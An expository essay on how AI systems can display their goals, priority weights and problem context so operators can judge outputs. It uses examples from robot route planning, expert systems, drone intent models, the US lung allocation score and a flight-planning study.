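# Representing an AI System's Goals, Priorities and Problem Context So That Users Can Judge Its Outputs

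## Why an output cannot be judged without its goal and context

The operator of an AI system, meaning the person who must accept, reject or correct its recommendations, plans and answers, often sees only those outputs. To judge them, the operator also needs to know what the system was trying to achieve, which goals it put first when they conflicted, and what facts about the situation it used. Research on supplying this information began with the medical advice programs of the 1970s and now covers route planners, robots that learn from reward, and language models that follow written instructions.

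Suppose a delivery robot has to carry a package to the far end of an office building. It proposes route A, although a route B exists.

| Route | Travel time | Expected collisions | Private rooms crossed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (proposed) | 10 minutes | 0.2 | 1 |
| B | 6 minutes | 0.6 | 3 |

The figures are invented, but the set-up comes from *Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning* (Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan, 2020), where a robot has to arrive soon, avoid obstacles and keep out of areas where it would disturb people. "Expected collisions" is an average, so over ten trips on route B the robot would hit something about six times.

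Whether A is a sensible choice depends on what the robot is carrying. B is four minutes faster but involves 0.4 more collisions and passes through two more private rooms. If the package is a blood sample on its way to an operating theatre, four minutes probably matter more than a bumped chair. If it is printer paper, hardly anyone would want the robot driving through three people's offices to save four minutes. The figures in the table are the same in both cases. Borgo, Cashmore and Magazzeni (2018) make the same point more generally in *Towards Providing Explanations for AI Planner Decisions*. When one plan takes longer but costs less money, either may be better, depending on how much time and money are worth.

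The numbers in the table also depend on a map the operator can't see. The map used by Sukkerd and colleagues' robot records distances, the density of obstacles on each stretch, and whether an area is public, semi-private or private. The robot may collide with something whenever it drives at full speed through a stretch with obstacles. If somebody cleared the corridor on route B last week and nobody updated the map, the 0.6 is wrong, and the case for A may no longer hold.

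People judge such plans poorly when the robot's priorities differ from their own. Sukkerd and colleagues gave 99 online participants a price list (so many dollars per second of travel, per collision and so on), then showed them a map, the robot's plan and its three estimates, and asked whether this was the best plan available at those prices. The robot had computed the plan with the participant's prices in half of the scenarios and with different prices in the other half. About half of the participants also received an explanation of the trade-offs. The odds of a correct answer were about 0.36 times as high when the prices differed as when they matched, but confidence did not change significantly. For a typical participant without the explanation, the fitted coefficients imply roughly 68% correct answers when the prices matched and 44% when they differed, which is worse than guessing on a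 yes-or-no question. Few operators have their preferences laid out in dollars, as these participants did.

A goal is a result the system works towards, such as the package arriving. A priority determines which aim gives way when two conflict. A hard constraint is a condition that every acceptable output must meet ("never enter the server room"). A soft goal is an aim the system tries to meet but may give up for others ("keep out of private rooms"). Many systems combine their aims in an objective function, a formula that scores each possible output using a number called a weight for how much each concern counts. The system then picks the output with the best score. A policy is a rule for picking an action in every situation, including after the robot bumps into a chair. The problem context is all the facts, assumptions, data and limits the system took as given when it worked out the output.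 For the robot, these include the map and its date, the obstacle densities, and its two driving speeds.

### Three faults with one symptom

If the operator thinks route A is a bad choice, the system may have had the wrong goal or incorrect information about the situation, or it may have miscalculated.

With a wrong goal, the map is accurate and the arithmetic is sound, but the objective function puts a heavy penalty on private rooms and the operator needs the package in a hurry. Sometimes the aim that matters isn't in the system at all. Borgo and colleagues work through a problem with two packages, two drivers and two trucks. The planner sends out both trucks and finishes at time 62. Their imagined user would rather keep one truck in reserve, and tells the planner to load the first package into the truck that already holds the second. When the planner starts again from the beginning with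 that demand, it swaps the packages between the trucks and still sends out both. By the goals in its problem file this is a perfectly good plan. Nobody had written down that a spare truck was worth anything. (A plan with one truck exists, and finishes at 104.)

In the cleared corridor example, the formula matches what the operator wants and the planner applies it correctly, but the planner's information about the building is out of date.

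With a wrong calculation, the goal and map are both fine, but the search stops too early and misses a route C that is as fast as B and as unobtrusive as A.

In all three cases the screen shows "route A", but the right repair may be to change the priorities, correct the map, or fix the planner, and choosing the wrong one does damage. An operator who gives speed more weight to compensate for a stale map may get route B now, but the robot will take too many risks later in a corridor where the map is right.

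To tell the faults apart, the operator needs to see the system's goals and their ranking, and compare them with their own. They also need the facts the system relied on, to compare with the actual building, and the main alternatives with their figures, to check that route A is the best under that ranking and those facts. This last check depends on knowing the system's goals and facts, because a route can only be miscalculated relative to a goal and a map.

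Watching a delivery robot for a while may not be enough for its operator to work out its goal. People can infer goals from behaviour, even when it includes mistakes. In *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents*, Alanqary, Lin and colleagues (2021) showed participants a simulated agent that was either trying to reach one of three gems in a maze with locked doors or stacking lettered blocks to spell one of five words. In one run, the agent wasted a key and locked itself out of the gem it was after, but participants still identified the right gem. However, they could see the whole maze and had a short list of possible goals, and the robot's operator has neither advantage. Even in these small worlds, the same behaviour could be interpreted in several ways. In everyday life, someone who turns back for their keys one step from the house seems to have made a slip, while someone who turns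 back at the bus stop seems to have planned badly. The researchers had to design their sequences to make one interpretation likelier than the other.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that behaviour alone does not split uniquely into a goal and a method of pursuing it. A robot that always takes the slow, quiet route may have a good planner and a heavy penalty for entering private rooms, or a bad planner and a heavy penalty for taking too long. Watching it in more buildings doesn't show which explanation is right, and neither does choosing the simplest one, since simple explanations can be badly wrong about an agent's goal. The paper is about machines inferring what humans want, but the result applies equally to humans inferring a machine's goal. The missing information has to come from a source other than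 behaviour, and for a machine the obvious source is the people who built it.

### What the expert systems left out

The builders of expert systems met this problem early. These programs stored specialists' knowledge as if-then rules, and the best known of them, MYCIN, advised physicians on treating infections. In one consultation, MYCIN prompts the user to say whether the patient is a "compromised host", someone with weakened defences. The user types WHY, and the program prints a rule showing that the answer will help establish whether the patient is immunosuppressed. A second WHY brings up a rule about steroids, and a third brings up a rule that connects steroids with the bacteria that might be causing the patient's meningitis. *Machine Reasoning Explainability* (Čyras, Badrinath and colleagues, 2020) classes such answers as trace explanations and repeats the standard complaint that they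 lack the system's general goals and strategy.

When William Clancey tried to teach medical students with MYCIN's rules, he found that the rules left out much of the reasoning behind them. He published the analysis in 1983 as *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*, and an edited version followed as *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*. A student might ask why the program tests one hypothesis before another. Often the reason was that somebody had typed in the rules in that order. Even when the order reflected medical thinking, as when the program established that the infection was meningitis before testing whether it was bacterial, the rule's author had recorded only the resulting order.

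Clancey's favourite example is a rule against prescribing tetracycline to patients under eight. The rule omits the reason, which is that the drug settles in growing bones and permanently blackens the teeth. A physician who knows this also knows when to break the rule, because discoloured teeth matter less than an infection that could kill the child. The rule therefore contains a priority that its readers can't see. MYCIN's numbers had the same defect. A rule might attach 0.4 to *E. coli*, and Clancey notes that such "certainty factors" generally mixed probability with a judgement of harms and benefits. A reader of the 0.4 can't tell whether the expert thought *E. coli* was likely or thought it was dangerous to miss, so a wrong goal and a wrong picture of the patient could both go unnoticed in the same number.

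Clancey sorted the missing knowledge into strategy (the plan that orders goals and hypotheses), structure (the categories the plan refers to, such as common and unusual causes of a disease) and support (the facts that justify a rule). In a rebuilt program, NEOMYCIN, he and his colleagues wrote the strategy separately, in general terms. One instruction is to pursue unusual causes, if there are any. It follows the instruction about common causes, and the program records that this order is deliberate. For bacterial meningitis, the program then uses the label "unusual causes" to retrieve the particular bacteria to consider. The rebuilding took many hours with the original rule authors, who had to reconstruct what they had meant.

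Ten years later, in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, Clancey (1993) still stood by the three categories but had changed his mind about justifications. He had treated them as objective proof that a rule was correct. He now saw them as design rationales, which record why people built the system as they did and what was wrong with the previous version. That seems right, and it should temper expectations of any displayed goal or reason, which shows the operator what the makers had in mind even if they were mistaken.

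William Swartout (1983), in *XPLAIN*, found the same gap in a program that advised on digitalis, a heart drug with a small margin between a helpful dose and a poisonous one. The old version asked for the patient's calcium level. If the physician typed "why?", it replied that its top goal was to begin therapy, that one step was to check sensitivities, and that it was now checking sensitivity due to calcium. This was true but didn't explain what calcium has to do with digitalis. Both high calcium and digitalis make a dangerous heart rhythm more likely, so the program reduced the dose when calcium was high. The programmer knew this reason, but the code could run without it. Swartout compares this to baking a cake from a recipe without knowing what the baking powder is for.

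His remedy was to have a second program, XPLAIN, write the advisor and record how it did so. XPLAIN started from the goal "Administer Digitalis" and broke it into narrower goals, such as anticipating toxicity, until it reached basic computer operations. It drew on a "domain model" of medical facts (what causes what) and a separate set of "domain principles" on how to act (if the patient has something that makes a drug more dangerous, give less). XPLAIN could then answer "why?" by citing the goal, the causal chain and the resulting change of dose. This is close to what the robot's operator needs, because the goal, facts and derivation are recorded separately and a reader can dispute one without disputing the others. However, the developer had to supply any numerical weights the reasoning needed, and XPLAIN had no derivation for those numbers.

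XPLAIN also did not address users' questions about what the program was asking them. When Swartout let medical students and fellows try the old program in 1979, it asked whether the patient's kidney function was "stable", and one of them didn't know how to answer because the function was abnormal but not changing. A misunderstanding of that kind puts a wrong fact into the problem context before any reasoning starts.

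### Where the goal sits in different systems

Planners and optimisers with a written objective are the easiest case, because the formula exists and changing it has visible effects. In *Motion Planning for Collision-resilient Mobile Robots in Obstacle-cluttered Unknown Environments* (2020), a lower weight on risk sends the robot through two narrow corridors to shorten the trip. Operators mostly need someone to show them the weights and explain what they mean in terms of minutes and collisions.

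A system that learned from reward has a formula too, but the formula was used during training. The robot in *Reinforcement Learning for Robot Navigation with Adaptive Forward Simulation Time* (2021) trained on a reward for avoiding collisions and arriving as soon as possible. The resulting policy assigns a probability to each action in each state, where an action is a forward speed, a turning speed and a duration. The policy has no entry for how many minutes of delay a collision is worth. The makers can publish the reward, but that would not show whether the trained robot makes the same trade-off in a new building.

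Language models receive their goals in prose, often in a system prompt, the standing instructions that precede the user's first message. "Deliver quickly but respect people's privacy" is easy to read but doesn't specify how much speed to give up for privacy, so the model's interpretation is another possible source of a wrong goal. Evaluators of language-model agents, which plan and act through software tools, have begun to distinguish this kind of error from others. *Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026) has six categories of error, including misreading what the user wants, faulty logic such as a missing prerequisite, and misunderstanding what a tool does. One plan can contain errors from several categories. The benchmark uses a language model as its judge and gives it reference solutions for comparison, which an operator usually doesn't have.

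*What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025) relies on the agent's own record instead. Under its instructions, the judge must copy out the agent's plan or state that it cannot find one, and must treat ignoring key context as a flaw in the plan. If the agent changed course midway, the judge must check whether the tool outputs and error messages just before the change justified it.

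## Choosing and writing down the goals and priorities

Before a system can display its goals, someone has to decide what they are and write them in a form that both the program and the operator can use. Much of this work comes before programming and starts with the people who already do the job.

### Finding the aims in the operator's work

MITRE, a non-profit organisation that runs research centres for the US government, publishes advice on interviewing experts in its *Human-Machine Teaming Systems Engineering Guide* (McDermott, Dominguez and colleagues, 2018). The guide calls for at least three to five experienced people in each role, so a system for a pilot, a co-pilot and a mission manager needs nine or more interviews of about 90 minutes each. Experts often answer vaguely ("my job is to enforce the schedule"), and the interviewer then has to ask for an example. The guide also suggests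 asking what would worry them most if a brand-new person took over their job, which seems well suited to drawing out priorities that nobody has written down. Someone who has delivered post in an office building for years might answer that a newcomer would walk in on private meetings. Avoiding such interruptions is a soft goal for the delivery robot that might never have appeared in a list of requirements.

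The analyst then arranges the answers. In goal-directed task analysis, the analyst starts with one overall goal, splits it into sub-goals, and lists the decisions under each sub-goal and the information each decision needs. For the robot, the overall goal is "deliver the package", a sub-goal is "choose a route", the decision is between A and B, and the information needed is distances, obstacles and types of area.

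Cognitive work analysis starts from the workplace instead. Its best-known tool is the abstraction hierarchy, which the engineer Jens Rasmussen developed for industrial plants. Its five levels are the purpose of the workplace, the values and priorities that people there apply, the general functions, the workings of the equipment, and the physical objects. The level above an item explains why it is there, and the level below explains how it works. For example, a bumper absorbs impacts, which protects people and packages, and protecting them is part of delivering well. An object or rule with nothing above it suggests that the analyst has missed an aim.

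*Operationalized Intent for Improving Coordination in Human-Agent Teams* (Schneider, 2020) uses goal-directed task analysis for military drones because that method models goals explicitly. Schneider wanted software agents to be able to estimate how an operator wants a job done. But the operator and the agents share the written model, so the operator can also use it to see which priorities the agents are following.

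The model has two parts. One is a ranked list of "quality goals", which describe how to do the job, such as staying in the air for as long as possible or being ready to manoeuvre. The other is a list of constraints, each with a status. "Normal" means the constraint isn't limiting anything, "enforced" means it is, and "overridden" means the operator has told the agents to ignore it. For example, the pilot has to override the rule against descending below the minimum safe altitude in order to land.

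Schneider also gives tests for a useful quality goal. At least one agent must be able to change its behaviour in response to it. The operator must be able to understand it and distinguish it from the other goals. Designers must be able to turn it into a computation, and agents must be free to violate it when something else matters more. "Operate safely" fails because it is hard to interpret, it overlaps with other goals, and nobody would want an agent to violate it. Schneider replaces it with a constraint, "Do not operate above critical thresholds", and a quality goal, "Avoid operation outside normal range". An agent can then run an engine hotter than usual when the mission requires it, but never past the critical temperature.

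He asked seven drone operators, who averaged about 1,500 flight hours, to rank nine quality goals at several points in three simulated missions, to see whether their rankings changed with the situation and whether they agreed with each other. He measured the distance between two rankings by adding up how many places each goal had moved and dividing by the largest possible total, which is 40 for nine goals. A distance of 0 means the rankings are identical. If only the top and bottom goals swap, each moves eight places and the distance is 16/40, or 0.4.

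No operator gave the same ranking twice within a mission, and an operator's two most different rankings were generally more than 0.4 apart. The operators also disagreed with one another in similar situations. The distances between their rankings were significantly above 0.4 at 12 of the 19 points that Schneider compared, and significantly below it at only two. At 17 of the 19 points, though, the operators agreed more than random rankings would. Some of the disagreement is noise, because Schneider had told the operators to put irrelevant goals at the bottom in any order. Still, a designer who interviews one expert and writes down one ranking has probably recorded only that person's priorities in one kind of situation.

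The choice of scenarios matters too. An operator ranked time in the air first only once, but the missions were short and began with a full tank. "Maximize Mission Effects" was almost always near the top, so its rank did little to distinguish one situation from another.

McDermott and colleagues recommend that a system show operators which goals it is pursuing in a given task, give them a simple way to enter and edit constraints, and make those constraints easy to see. Users should also be able to understand the automation's priorities and read the reasons for the design. The automation shouldn't stop operators from exceeding normal limits when they judge it necessary, and Schneider's "overridden" status allows them to do so.

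### Forms a priority can take

Programs can choose between options without any record of the reasons. Klein (1987), in *Explaining and Refining Decision-Theoretic Choices*, calls this an implicit model of choice. The programmer may have fixed the order of the options in advance, hidden it in an algorithm, or left it arbitrary. An explicit model has options that correspond to things the user recognises, a written record of the factors that affect the choice, and a theory of how to combine them.

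Klein gives the example of a computer operator whose print queue is about to overflow because a huge file is waiting for a broken printer. He can delete the file and anger its owner, print it on expensive paper, copy it to tape, or send it back. A program with the single rule "if the queue is nearly full, copy to tape" might work well on most days. But the rule doesn't show whether the file is copied to tape to save paper or to keep its owner happy, so nobody would know whether to change the rule when paper gets cheaper.

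An explicit model can take several forms, and each lets the operator read off something different.

| Form | Example for the robot | What the operator can read off |
|---|---|---|
| Hard constraint | Never enter the server room | What the robot must not do |
| Threshold | Arrive within 8 minutes | Which results are good enough |
| Soft goal | Keep out of private rooms | What the robot tries to do, but not what it will give up for it |
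| Priority order | Collisions first, then time, then rooms | Which aim wins when two conflict |
| Weights | 1 per minute, 5 per collision, 2 per room | How much of one aim the robot gives up for another |
| Preference statements | Other things equal, fewer private rooms is better | Which plan is better when they differ in one respect |

Goals that a plan either meets or fails are the easiest to read, but they often aren't enough to choose between plans. Routes A and B both deliver the package, so the goal "deliver the package" is no reason to prefer either. Wellman and Doyle (1991) make this point in *Preferential Semantics for Goals*, and add that such goals give no guidance when no plan achieves them. In their example, a hungry monkey's only goal is to have bananas, so a plan that gets them quickly counts as no better than one that takes all day and includes a fall.

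Thresholds have the same weakness. A limit of 8 minutes rules out route A, which takes 10, and a limit of 0.5 expected collisions rules out route B, which has 0.6. With both limits, the robot has no route and no basis for choosing which limit to relax. The time limit also treats a trip of 8 minutes and one second as no better than a trip of an hour.

Wellman and Doyle propose to define a goal as something preferable to its opposite when everything else stays the same, and designers can use this definition to test candidate goals. Wearing a raincoat isn't a goal by this definition, because people prefer to wear one when it rains and prefer not to when it doesn't. The underlying goal is to stay dry. "Drive at half speed" isn't a goal either. The robot in the study by Sukkerd and colleagues risks a collision only when it drives at full speed past obstacles, so driving at half speed in a clear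 corridor just wastes time. The goal to write down is "avoid collisions".

Even well-chosen goals of this kind leave many choices open. They can rank two plans only if one meets every goal that the other meets and the plans are otherwise identical. Wellman and Doyle conclude that to rank other pairs of plans, someone has to specify how strong the competing preferences are and how they interact.

In *Using Qualitative Preferences to Guide Schedule Optimization*, a 2023 thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Wells builds a scheduling program on "other things equal" statements. The program converts them into a numerical score and uses it to choose a schedule. Wells argues that people struggle to see trends in purely numerical priorities and machines struggle with the subtleties of ordinary language, and proposes that these statements suit both. For the robot, the statements might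 be "a shorter trip is better" and "fewer private rooms is better", each with everything else equal. These don't determine whether A or B is better, because A is slower but crosses fewer rooms. A program that has to pick one must assume something the operator never wrote down. Wells's program can find where another statement would replace an assumption, and can offer repairs. Here the missing statement might be "avoiding two rooms is worth a delay of four minutes".

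A strict priority order does settle the choice, because the second aim counts only when plans tie on the first. Suppose the robot puts collisions first, and a route D has 0.19 expected collisions, takes 45 minutes and crosses 12 private rooms. D beats A, which has 0.2 expected collisions, takes 10 minutes and crosses one room. Over a hundred trips, the robot would drive an extra 58 hours to avoid one collision on average, which is probably not what the operator meant by "safety first".

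Treating small differences in the first aim as ties can leave the robot with no best route. If differences of less than 0.05 expected collisions count as ties, and the faster route wins a tie, then A (0.20 collisions, 10 minutes) beats route F (0.16, 12 minutes), and F beats route G (0.12, 14 minutes). But G beats A because it has 0.08 fewer collisions, so every route loses to another. A fixed cap avoids this. If the robot takes the fastest route with at most 0.25 expected collisions, it chooses A.

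Schneider's ranking of quality goals isn't strict, since the agents may give up some of a higher goal to gain more of a lower one. He leaves the agents' designers to work out how much weight each rank carries, so the operator can't tell this from the list.

### Reading and setting weights

Weights make those amounts visible. Suppose a minute costs 1, a collision costs 5 and a private room costs 2:

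- Route A: 10 × 1 + 0.2 × 5 + 1 × 2 = 13
- Route B: 6 × 1 + 0.6 × 5 + 3 × 2 = 15

The robot picks A because its total is lower. B scores 4 lower on time, but 2 higher on collisions and 4 higher on private rooms.

An operator who is in a hurry needs to know how much more weight a minute would need before the robot switched to B. If a minute has weight *m*, route A's total is 10*m* + 3 and route B's is 6*m* + 9. The totals are equal when *m* is 1.5, and above that B's is lower. The operator with the blood sample can then ask whether saving four minutes is worth an extra 0.4 collisions and two more private rooms.

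B also wins if the weight on rooms drops below 1. The collision weight can't change this choice, because even at zero the two routes tie at 12. The choice depends on how minutes compare with rooms, but an operator who saw only the three weights could easily assume that the collision weight of 5 mattered most and argue about that instead.

A weight is meaningful only for a particular unit. If a programmer starts recording time in seconds and leaves its weight at 1, A's weighted total becomes 603 and B's becomes 369. The robot then switches to B, which has the lower total, although nobody changed its priorities. Doubling all three weights leaves every choice the same because only their ratios matter.

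Many systems put each concern on a scale from 0 for the worst result to 1 for the best before weighting it, so a concern's influence depends on where its scale starts and ends as well as on its weight. *Model-Based Explanation for Automated Decision Making* (Garlan, 2021) presents an objective function for a navigating robot that gives a weight of 0.8 to travel time, 0.1 to safety and 0.1 to intrusiveness. Suppose the time scale runs from 0 to 60 minutes, the collision scale from 0 to 1 and the room scale from 0 to 10. Route B's four-minute advantage earns it 0.8 × 4/60, or about 0.053. Route A earns 0.04 for fewer collisions and 0.02 for fewer rooms, a total of 0.06, so A wins even though time has eight times the weight of safety. If the designer ends the time scale at 30 minutes instead, B's advantage doubles to about 0.107 and B wins with the same weights.

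This also makes it hard to ask people for weights. The method Garlan describes uses pairwise comparison, in which each stakeholder states how much more important one concern is than another, for every pair, and the program derives the weights from the answers. (It puts the answers in a matrix and takes the principal eigenvector, a standard way to average ratios that may not quite agree.) For example, someone who rates speed as eight times as important as either safety or intrusiveness, and rates those two as equal, gets weights of 0.8 for speed and 0.1 for each of the others.

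The program then checks for contradictions. If speed counts eight times as much as safety, and safety twice as much as intrusiveness, speed should count sixteen times as much as intrusiveness, and a person who answers "three times" has to reconsider. When people disagree with each other, the program suggests ways to reach agreement. In one example, an end user cares most about speed, while other participants represent safety and energy. The user can soften their preference for speed or try to persuade the safety or energy expert to compromise.

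Questions about priorities can be unclear even if the answers are checked for contradictions. "How much more important is speed than safety?" gives no amounts, so one person may picture a delay of a minute and another a delay of an hour. It's safer to ask how many minutes someone would wait to keep the robot out of one private room. An answer of "two" gives the weight directly, and anyone who later reads "one private room counts as much as two minutes" can disagree with it.

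Weighted sums have a limitation that no amount of careful questioning removes. Suppose a fast route costs 4 for time and 10 for disturbance, a quiet route costs 10 and 4, and a middle route costs 8 and 8. All three are non-dominated (or Pareto-optimal), meaning that no other route beats them on one concern without being worse on another. Many people would choose the middle one. But if time gets a weight of *w* and disturbance gets 1 − *w*, the totals are:

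- Fast route: 4*w* + 10(1 − *w*)
- Quiet route: 10*w* + 4(1 − *w*)
- Middle route: 8

The totals for the fast and quiet routes always add up to 14, so at least one of them is 7 or less, and the middle route loses at every setting. An operator who keeps adjusting the weights will see the robot jump from the fast route to the quiet one, and may conclude that no compromise exists. But if the operator adds a constraint that neither cost may exceed 9, the middle route is the only one left.

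### Measures that people recognise

People can understand a weight of 5 per collision because they know what a collision is. Sukkerd and colleagues require the designer to tie every term in the objective function to a concept people already understand, and they distinguish three kinds of measure.

| Kind of measure | Example | Wording for the operator |
|---|---|---|
| Count of events | Collisions | "the expected number of collisions is 0.8" |
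| Standard measurement | Travel time | "the expected travel time is 10 minutes" |
| Graded description | Intrusiveness | Non-intrusive at 5 locations, somewhat intrusive at 2 |

Intrusiveness is harder to quantify than the other objectives because it has no unit, so the designer assigns penalties for the planner to add up, for example 0 for a public area, 1 for a semi-private area and 3 for a private one. But a total of 3 could mean that the robot entered one private office or passed through three semi-private areas. Sukkerd and colleagues therefore report how often the robot is expected to be "not intrusive", "somewhat intrusive" or "very intrusive" instead of the total, and let the operator judge.

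The display should also show the penalties, because they reflect priorities that the designer chose. In my invented example, the designer decided that one private office is as bad as three semi-private areas.

 Someone who sees only the counts has no way to question it.

The designer also has to link each measure to the facts on the robot's map, so that the operator can trace a displayed travel time back to distances and check them. The designer gives each measure an everyday name, which the program inserts into ready-made sentences.

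Small differences in how a measure is worded can matter, because a weight that suits one measure may not suit a similar one. Garlan's slides describe one plan by its "probability of collision" and another by its expected number of collisions. These are close when collisions are rare, but a robot can hit three chairs on one trip, so the expected number can exceed 1, which a probability can't.

### A published objective: ranking patients for donor lungs

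The United States uses a published weighted score, the Composite Allocation Score, to decide who is offered donor lungs first. For each organ, the candidate with the most points has the highest priority. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), the national transplant system, launched the policy on 9 March 2023, according to Transplant Living's *New lung allocation policy in effect*.

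To help choose the weights, Valapour and colleagues built several versions of the score with different weights for medical urgency, survival after the transplant, and ease of getting the organ to the patient. They simulated how each version might affect deaths on the waiting list, survival after transplants, and transplant programmes, and presented the findings to the network's lung committee. The committee could then compare the likely results of different weights instead of judging in the abstract how important urgency is.

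The original weights were 25 points for waiting-list survival, 25 for survival after the transplant, 15 for biological factors that make a match harder to find, 25 for patient access (children and people who have donated an organ), and 10 for placement efficiency, which depends on distance. The federal Health Resources and Services Administration's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* explains why they changed. In October 2025, the agency's preliminary analyses found that organs were going to patients out of ranked order more often, and that the rise correlated with the 2023 policy. The OPTN board responded by raising placement efficiency to 15 points and reducing the other weights proportionally. The change took effect in May 2026 as an emergency measure, while the formal proposal went out for public comment.

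Here is the current score for an invented adult who has never donated an organ. The "share" is the fraction of the available points that the patient earns.

| Part of the score | Points available | Patient's share | Patient's points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting-list survival | 23.6111 | 0.7 | 16.53 |
| Survival after transplant | 23.6111 | 0.6 | 14.17 |
| Blood type | 4.7222 | 0.5 | 2.36 |
| Antibodies against donors | 4.7222 | 0.1 | 0.47 |
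| Height | 4.7222 | 0.2 | 0.94 |
| Under 18 | 18.8889 | 0 | 0 |
| Prior living donor | 4.7222 | 0 | 0 |
| Placement efficiency | 15 | 0.4 | 6.00 |
| **Total** | **100** | | **40.47** |

Most of this patient's points come from urgency and from a fairly good outlook after surgery. Patients get more urgency points the less likely they are to survive a year on the waiting list. This patient can't get the points for children and past donors, so it isn't useful to treat the total of 40.47 as a mark out of 100. The total also applies to one offer only, and would be higher for lungs from a closer hospital because the patient would get more placement points.

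Now suppose a second patient differs only in being less urgent, with a share of 0.5 for waiting-list survival, and closer to the donor, with a share of 0.8 for placement. This patient's total is 41.75, so they get the first offer. Under the old weights, the more urgent patient would have led by 40.5 to 39.5 (treating the two distance scales then in use as one). The order changed because waiting-list survival used to carry 2.5 times as many points as placement and now carries about 1.6 times as many.

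The change cut the other parts of the score proportionally, so they kept their ratios to each other, but each counted for less relative to distance. The network's lung committee had unanimously opposed the change out of concern that more urgent patients might die waiting, according to *An Urgent Advocacy Update on Lung Allocation Changes* by the Lung Transplant Foundation, a patient group. The foundation also objected that the board had skipped the customary public comment period.

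Because the weights are public, critics could object to particular numbers. In a comment on HRSA's page, Neeraj Sinha wrote that transplant rates for patients with blood type O had fallen soon after the score was introduced, and that a correction in September 2023 had raised their blood-type points to 5.0. The across-the-board cut lowered them to 4.7222. Sinha objected that the network had reversed part of a blood-type correction to solve a logistics problem.

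## Recording the problem context and its limits

If a patient's file contains an old test result, the total will be wrong whatever the weights are, and nobody can detect the error from the published weights. The patient also needs a record of the problem context behind the total, just as the delivery robot's operator needs one for the choice of route.

### What the record contains

Here is an invented record for route A.

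| Entry | The robot's record | What the operator might catch |
|---|---|---|
| Current state | In the post room, battery at 60%, carrying printer paper | The package is actually a blood sample |
| Data, with source and age | Obstacles: robot's sensors, 12 days ago. Room types: last year's floor plan | Somebody has cleared the corridor on route B since then |
| Assumptions | All doors on the route are open | Today is a holiday and the doors are locked |
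| Options compared | A and B | A short cut across the courtyard is missing |
| Factors left out | Meetings, wet floors | A board meeting is about to start next to route A |

The operator doesn't have to check every entry before every trip. With the weights used earlier (1 per minute, 5 per collision, 2 per private room), route A has a total penalty of 13 and route B has 15. B becomes the better route if its expected collisions fall from 0.6 to below 0.2, or if A takes more than 12 minutes. If one room on route B was wrongly labelled private, correcting the label would only make the totals equal. The operator should first check the obstacle reading on route B and anything that might delay the robot on route A.

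To judge from an entry's age whether it is still accurate, the operator needs to know how fast the thing it describes changes. A floor plan from last year is probably fine, but an obstacle reading from last week may not be. The operator also needs to know the entry's source, because a map may assign a default obstacle density of 0 to a corridor the robot has never visited. That entry looks the same as the 0 for a corridor the robot has just found empty.

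If the courtyard route is missing, the operator should be able to look up whether the map omits it, a hard constraint rules it out, or the search stopped too early. For a language-model agent, the context also includes the documents and tool results it has read so far.

The factors left out are the hardest entry to write, because designers can list only the omissions they know about. Listing everything an expert would consider and crossing off what the program uses can help find more. Smith, McCoy and colleagues give such a list for changing an aircraft's route in flight in *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*. It includes the plane's position and weight, the actual and forecast weather, the uncertainty of the forecast, passengers' connections, possible landing airports and nearby planes. Their planning tool searched for the shortest route to a chosen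 destination within set limits on turbulence and precipitation. The search did not consider the uncertainty of the forecast, an omission that turned out to matter.

### Professionals and a brittle flight planner

Brittleness is the failure of a system outside the conditions its designers foresaw. *Brittleness in the design of cooperative problem-solving systems* (Smith, McCoy and Layton, 1997) points out that nobody can anticipate every scenario, and that designers may also simplify the model deliberately to save time or money, misjudge how the system will behave, or make mistakes in building it. Of these causes, designers can be sure of knowing only their deliberate simplifications in advance, so the context record should include at least those.

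The usual safeguard is to leave the final decision to a person. Smith and colleagues tested how well this works with 30 airline pilots and 27 dispatchers, the airline staff who help plan flights from the ground. *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning* (Layton, Smith and McCoy, 1994) gives the pilots' results in detail. These pilots averaged 9,300 hours of commercial flying. Each trained on one of three versions of the tool, ten pilots per version, and then decided what to do on four flights with bad weather ahead.

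- **Sketching:** The pilot drew a route by clicking on navigation points, and the computer filled in altitudes, fuel and arrival time.
- **Suggestions on request:** The pilot could also set limits on turbulence and precipitation and ask the computer for the shortest route within them.
- **Automatic suggestions:** The computer also displayed a route as soon as it detected a problem, with the limits set to no turbulence and no precipitation.

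The program treated weather forecasts as certain. On a flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio, it therefore suggested a poor route to the east, between two severe thunderstorms that could grow and merge. One pilot in ten chose that route with the sketching version, three in ten with suggestions on request, and four in ten with automatic suggestions.

Four of ten pilots accepted a poor plan with one design, compared with one of ten with the other. That difference could easily be due to chance (Fisher's exact test gives *p* ≈ 0.30), but Smith, McCoy and colleagues write in their abstract that the design caused "four times as many pilots" to accept the plan.

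A flight from Portland to Northbrook provides stronger evidence that suggestions changed how pilots thought. Eighteen of the 20 pilots who could get a suggestion took the computer's route around the storm, compared with two of the ten who sketched, a significant difference. Six of the sketchers stayed further north. To draw the next leg, they had to zoom in on the place where the route passed close to the storm, and their comments show they considered what would happen if the forecast was wrong. Most of the other pilots looked at a map of the whole country and concluded that the route was fine. All of these routes were reasonable, and even the researchers had not realized beforehand that the forecast's uncertainty would matter there.

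Some of the pilots who accepted the bad route to San Antonio had considered alternatives first. Nine of the ten who received automatic suggestions worked out routes in more than one direction. Several of them found the better western route, rejected it only because of moderate turbulence in its last third, and accepted the computer's suggestion instead. One said afterwards that he would prefer the western route.

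The instructions told these pilots that the suggestion was based on "no turbulence and no precipitation", so they knew the program's goal. They also needed to know that the program treated the forecast as certain. Layton and colleagues didn't test whether a warning about this would have changed anyone's decision. They found that some pilots planned the first part of a flight using the forecast when they should have used the current weather, apparently without realising which display they were viewing. The tool labelled the display time, but the researchers concluded that such labels have to be much more noticeable.

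Removing the suggestions would cause other problems. On a flight from Oakland, four of the ten sketchers went south into headwinds, a route that took about 8 minutes longer and used about 3% more fuel. Three of the sketchers hadn't looked at the wind display. Nineteen of the 20 pilots with access to suggestions went north. Layton and colleagues propose that the computer show the best route on each side of a storm, so that pilots have to compare the weather along both. It could also warn them when a route passes too close to a developing storm. They caution that pilots may still fixate on the displayed options and miss a better one.

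### Showing only the differences that matter

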